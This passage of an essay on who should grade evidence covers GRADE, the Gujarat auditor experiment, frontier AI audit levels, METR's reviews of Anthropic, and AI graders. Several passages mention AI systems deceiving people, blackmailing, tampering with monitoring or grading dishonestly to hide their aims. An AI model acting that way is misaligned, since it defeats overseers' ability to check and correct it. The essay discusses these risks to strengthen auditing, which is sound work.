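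Commentators soon said that masks don't work. Tom Jefferson, the review's lead author, encouraged this reading by telling an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference.

The interval doesn't support such a firm conclusion. If 100 in every 1,000 people would fall ill without masks, the interval runs from 28 fewer cases to 42 more. Many people would want to avoid 28 cases in every 1,000. Under Core GRADE's later rules, a reviewer who considered a change of 10 cases important would have lowered the rating by two levels, to "low", for imprecision alone.

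The trials also tested a different claim from the one in the headlines. They compared people whom researchers had asked to wear masks with people whom they had not. In a large trial in Bangladesh, the share of people who wore masks properly rose only from 13% to 42%. Suppose that a mask cuts its wearer's risk by 30% and does nothing for anyone else. The change in behaviour would then multiply the average risk by

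(1 − 0.42 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.13 × 0.3) ≈ 0.91

A real benefit of 30% would show up as a reduction of 9%, which a small trial could easily miss.

In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called "masks don't work" an inaccurate and misleading interpretation of the review. She said the review had examined whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. The summary for the general public had said the reviewers were "uncertain" whether masks helped, but people misread the review anyway, and she apologised for the summary's wording.

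Readers of alignment research can mistake a lack of evidence for something as evidence against it. A hasty reader could take Anthropic's inconclusive trial of a training method on Claude Sonnet 4 as proof that the method fails on large models. It is more dangerous to read "we found no evidence of deception" as "the model is honest", since a model that rarely lies could still pass a long run of tests.

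The usual safeguard is standard wording and a table showing the size of each effect and the certainty of the evidence. Sarah Rosenbaum and colleagues reported in 2010 that, in two small randomised trials, readers understood a review's main results better when it included such a table. But the mask review had both, and most people read about it in the news, where neither appeared. Stating the limit of the evidence in the main sentence, for instance "these trials could not rule out a reduction of a quarter", would probably help more, because journalists are more likely to copy a sentence than a table.

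### Demanding a high grade before acting

Others read a low grade correctly and conclude that nobody should act until it rises. That conclusion is central to the dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy.

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use, and he wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. At about the same time, researchers including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. They asked for more research on risks, more openness from developers and better monitoring of AI in use, and did not want governments simply to wait. They worried that rules based on a poor understanding of the risks could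 hold back useful work without making anyone safer.

Hiscott thinks demands for proof favour the companies. AI firms do much of the safety research and have become more secretive since 2020, so a government that waits for evidence is often waiting for the firms to provide it. Independent academics are scarce. Hiscott cites a study of a few leading universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Hiscott's main comparison is with the tobacco industry. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

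The tobacco comparison is fair as a warning about incentives, but Hiscott pushes it too far. He‌ attributes it to self-interest when AI companies play down risks, and suggests that their leaders may be trying to gain influence over regulators when they emphasise risks. If both silence and warnings count against the companies, nothing they say could count in their favour. The tobacco companies also hid strong evidence of harm, whereas for many AI risks nobody has strong evidence yet.

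Much of the disagreement goes away when we ask what action the evidence has to support. Suppose that a measure costs *C*, and that it would prevent harm worth *H* if a suspected risk is real. It is worth taking when the probability *p* that the risk is real satisfies

*p* > *C* / *H*

If the harm would be $1 billion, a reporting rule that costs $10 million is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, while a ban that costs $500 million needs a probability above 50%. Weak evidence can therefore justify the reporting rule but not the ban. Hiscott mostly proposes cheaper measures, under which developers would register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor what happens after release. Bommasani's group also wanted more openness and monitoring, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. They still disagree about the costs. Hiscott expects process rules to be light and unlikely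 to lead to stricter ones, while opponents fear that paperwork will grow and burden small developers most.

An expert group that Li helped lead later recommended more transparency, and in 2025 Newsom signed a less burdensome law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Such a law depends on evidence and also produces it, but this one took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to know whether the reports will improve later decisions.

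Companies face the same choice about their own models. A manager who required "high" certainty that a model deceives people before restricting it might have to wait for real victims. OpenAI instead shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on evidence from internal tests. A clinical reviewer would be unlikely to rate that evidence "high" for harm in real use, but it was enough to justify a delay that the company could reverse at any time.

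## Who should assign the grades?

OpenAI's own staff judged the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders had good reason to believe their unfavourable verdict because it led the company to give up a planned release. Outsiders would have less reason to trust a favourable verdict from the same staff.

A good grader understands the evidence, can see all of it, and gains nothing from a high grade. Somebody also has to be able to afford the work. Each of the main candidates falls short somewhere:

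| Grader | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim's authors | Highest | Complete | None | Almost nothing |
| Peers and expert panels | High | Usually only what the authors publish | Varies, since many are colleagues or rivals | Days or weeks of experts' time |
| Paid auditors | High, but specialists are scarce | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more |
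| AI systems | Broad, with unproven judgement | Whatever people give them | Doubtful if a company's model grades the company | Very low for each claim |

### Authors

The people who run a study know it best because they know which training runs failed and which benchmarks they dropped. Chen and colleagues listed most of the weaknesses in their experiments, including the drop in instruction-following scores that Anthropic's summary left out.

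Authors gain the most from a high grade. Applicants for EU research funding stated their own readiness levels, and Héder worried that they would choose whichever level the call for proposals required.

Some authors grade their own work even when no decision depends on the grade. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers discuss their work, many posts open with an "epistemic status", a line about how confident the author is and why. A typical one might read "speculative, based on a weekend's experiments". *TastyBench*, a test of whether language models can predict how fast papers gain citations, similarly opens by calling itself an early-stage update and saying that citations are probably a flawed measure of good research.

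These notes are often candid, partly because no money or permission depends on them. But informal labels mean different things to different people. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, asked his colleagues what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

### Panels and forecasts

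In engineering and medicine, groups of experts usually assign the grades. A readiness assessment team comes from outside the programme it grades, and panels of specialists write most treatment guidelines. These experts may still have interests of their own. In a survey published by Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues in 2002, 87% of 100 doctors who had written guidelines had some tie to the drug industry. Only 7% thought their own ties had influenced their recommendations, but 19% thought their co-authors' ties had.

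People seem to notice others' conflicts of interest more readily than their own, so a panel can't rely on its members to judge themselves. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that the chair of a guideline panel have no conflicts and that members with conflicts be a minority.

Peers can also grade a finding by predicting whether it will replicate, which lets others check the grade later. In a prediction market, researchers trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A price of 70 cents suggests a 70% chance of success.

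In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects that had collected such forecasts for 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the findings replicated. If we count any price above 50 cents as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time. Surveys of researchers did almost as well. The correlation with the outcome was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for average survey answers, so a funder could get most of the benefit from a survey alone.

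Expertise explains only part of this success. In 2020 Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict the outcomes of 27 replications from short descriptions. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they were also told how strong the original statistical evidence was. The two studies used different sets of findings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a grader's access to the statistical evidence matters a lot.

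Forecasts could work for grading alignment methods if somebody ran enough replications to check them, and replications on small models would be cheap. A funder might ask peers to predict whether each of 50 claims would replicate, choose five at random to test, and pay the forecasters according to their accuracy on those five.

The forecasting question needs careful wording, because a forecast that a result will replicate on the same small model gives little information about the next frontier model. The question "Will this method halve the deception rate in the developer's next model?" is closer to what the developer needs to know, though only the developer could run that test.

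### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Volunteers can't spend months inside a company before every release, so somebody will have to pay for deeper checks. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from pollution control in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

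Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
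| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Technicians from engineering colleges repeated the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment, they also visited a sample of plants under the usual system so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

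Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of the plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but standard audits caught only 7%.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Those plants had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

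In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully when someone other than the company they were auditing assigned and paid them. The new system therefore did not work just by attracting more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements together, so they can't isolate the effect of each one. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if no one repeated the measurements, and auditors could still win business with a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. They also found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped.

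Even occasional checks can deter frequent cheating. If technicians recheck each reading with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, an auditor who falsifies ten readings will have at least one of them rechecked with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The regulator permanently adopted part of the system. In 2015 it issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, adds that auditors receive a predetermined fee (3ie, 2019).

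Honest grading is harder to enforce for AI companies than for Gujarat's factories. A second team can measure a smokestack's pollution, but two honest experts may disagree about whether the evidence for an alignment method is "low" or "very low". A different grade from a second expert therefore doesn't prove that the first one cheated. Repeat checks would work best on the facts behind the grade, such as whether rerunning the same test gives the score that the auditor reported.

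### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for audits of AI companies. The levels grade how much confidence an audit gives, not how well the company did. After a thorough audit, auditors could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
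|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, plus some private information | Anything the company hides, and gaps between its documents and its practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to models' internals, internal documents, interviews across departments | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models in full, and authority to examine any decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
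| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

In an AAL-1 audit, auditors might query a system for three weeks and find no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. In an AAL-2 audit, they might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, several million dollars a year. They thought that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 would be possible before 2027.

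A grade for an alignment method would be more useful if it came with an assurance level. "Readiness level 6" means less if the auditors took the company's word that an outside team had tried to defeat the method than if they watched the attempt. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model.

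The proposed rules for keeping auditors independent would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company, separate audits from consulting, and limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. Other industries often set this limit at 10% or 15%, but that may be hard to achieve with so few frontier AI companies.

They agree that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but consider this insufficient because the auditor may still want to be hired again. They list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, a regulator-managed fund, business customers in high-stakes industries, and a levy on the whole AI industry.

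Brundage and colleagues think that insurers would make good clients for auditors because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. That incentive covers only harms that the insurer would have to pay for. No insurer could cover the worst catastrophes, so auditors hired by insurers might concentrate on smaller losses. A regulator's fund is closer to the system in Gujarat, especially if the regulator also assigns the auditors. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among the options, because they found little evidence on how well any of them works.

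Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems, and these organisations would benefit from a rule that requires audits. This is a reason to get a second opinion on the proposal's costs and timetable, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. The supply of evaluators is also a constraint, as Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

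### METR and the evidence that readers could not see

METR, a nonprofit, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens (units of model use). Its 2026 reviews of Anthropic show that an independent, well-informed evaluator can still be unable to share its evidence with readers.

Anthropic's risk reports cover, among other things, how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. The report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

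The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

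The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers of the public report could not have known how close the figure was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

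METR then made its own estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked on it for over eleven weeks, from August to October, and held about 15 interviews. They saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI, and took no payment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

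Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and the evaluators state that it redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence.

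The public evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. In its main benchmark analysis, METR found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anyone who wants a firmer answer has to trust METR's reading of data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since other developers could apply a description of what makes AI research faster to their own work. But a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

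METR also needs companies to keep giving it access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to protect future access. The need for access would then affect evaluators much as repeat business affected Gujarat's auditors. Anthropic gave METR extensive access after the critical review in May, which is some evidence against the worry, but this is only one case, and nobody outside can know whether METR held anything back.

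A second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's judgement without publishing any secrets. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to oversee the company's mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not. A government could also demand the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. GAO's auditors found the missing technologies on the Columbia submarine because they could read the Navy's documents, whereas METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to share.

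### AI systems as graders

AI systems could grade thousands of claims cheaply. RAIL already grades projects this way. In another study, seven language models graded interpretability claims, although they often disagreed about the wording. Neither study could show that the models' grades were right.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared models with human experts on a related task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

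Before the discussions, the experts preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

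With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect. Someone who guessed every answer would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the chance that at least one would score above that range is

1 − 0.975¹⁹ ≈ 38%

Fable 5 may have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more time to reason and improved by the same amount in a second version of the test. Its best score is still well below the estimate for people. The rerun also suggests that models don't automatically get better at this task as they become more capable in general.

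The test doesn't show that models are bad at grading evidence, because the proposals had no results to grade. The answer counted as correct was also just a researcher's preference, formed after about ten minutes per proposal, and may have been wrong. Grading finished research involves more definite questions, such as how many models the authors trained or whether an outside team repeated the experiment. A model can look up these facts in a paper, and a person can check its answers.

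Models can also judge research well when there is a correct answer. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave language models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts that were identical except that one reported altered results. The models picked the real abstract 81% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63%. Predicting a result differs from judging how far to trust it, but the study suggests that TASTE's results may not hold for AI judgement in general.

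Other parts of grading are closer to what TASTE measured. A reviewer who decides how far a result on a small model applies to a large one must use judgement on a question where experts disagree and no one can look up the answer. Letting models make these decisions alone would be risky until they do better on such questions.

Baig and colleagues also found two biases that a grading system would have to address. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, though averaging over both orders reduces this effect. The models also favoured proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. A model that grades papers might similarly reward authors for repeating the checklist's wording.

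Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If seven independent graders were each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 71% of the time. But models trained on the same text may make the same mistakes, as with the interpretability grades. A company's model would be an especially poor grader of evidence about its own safety, because a model that was hiding its aims might also grade dishonestly.

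### Dividing the work

Different people could do different parts of the grading, because no single grader has the knowledge, access and independence needed at a price that would allow frequent grading. Authors would state the claim and its scope, since they know best what they tested. Outsiders would assign the grade, and anyone with relevant evidence could ask for a new grade.

Suppose a company claims that its training makes an email assistant less likely to blackmail people. The company would record the model, the tests, the failed attempts and the changes that would make the results out of date. An AI system could check that the record was complete and that its numbers matched the logs. A regulator or an industry body would then choose a qualified grader at random and pay them a fixed fee from a common fund. The grader would publish the grade and the reasons for it, and note any part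 that relied on private evidence.

Authors could still choose a claim that is easy to support, as the evaluation of Windows 2000 showed. This does little harm in a paper, because readers can see that the claim is narrow. When a grade is used for a gate decision, whoever relies on that decision should say which claim needs a grade.

Appeals can introduce a bias of their own. Suppose graders get 70 of 100 grades right, with 15 too high and 15 too low. If authors appeal against every grade that is too low and always win, 85 grades will be right. But the 15 remaining mistakes will all favour the authors, who have no reason to appeal against a grade that is too high. Critics therefore need the same right to challenge a grade, and a second grader should recheck some grades at random, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

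When a grade depends on private evidence, the second grader needs the same access as the first. A critic who saw only METR's published analysis could question its assumptions but not properly regrade its conclusion. Companies would have to agree to this access before the first audit starts, since they would have little reason to do so after a bad result.

The full procedure would be too slow and expensive for every alignment paper. Most papers could manage with the authors' statement, an automatic check and comments from peers, while independent graders focused on the few claims that a release or a large grant depends on. Even for those claims, random assignment would be difficult for some years. There are so few specialists that a randomly chosen grader may be a former employee of the company or a close colleague of the authors. Sometimes the only honest option will be to disclose the connection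 and add a second grader from elsewhere.

Two careful graders may still disagree. Averaging a "low" and a "moderate" would hide the disagreement, and the average would mean little because the grades are ordinal. It would be better to publish both grades with the reasons for each. If approval depends on the grade, the lower one should apply until an experiment settles the disagreement.
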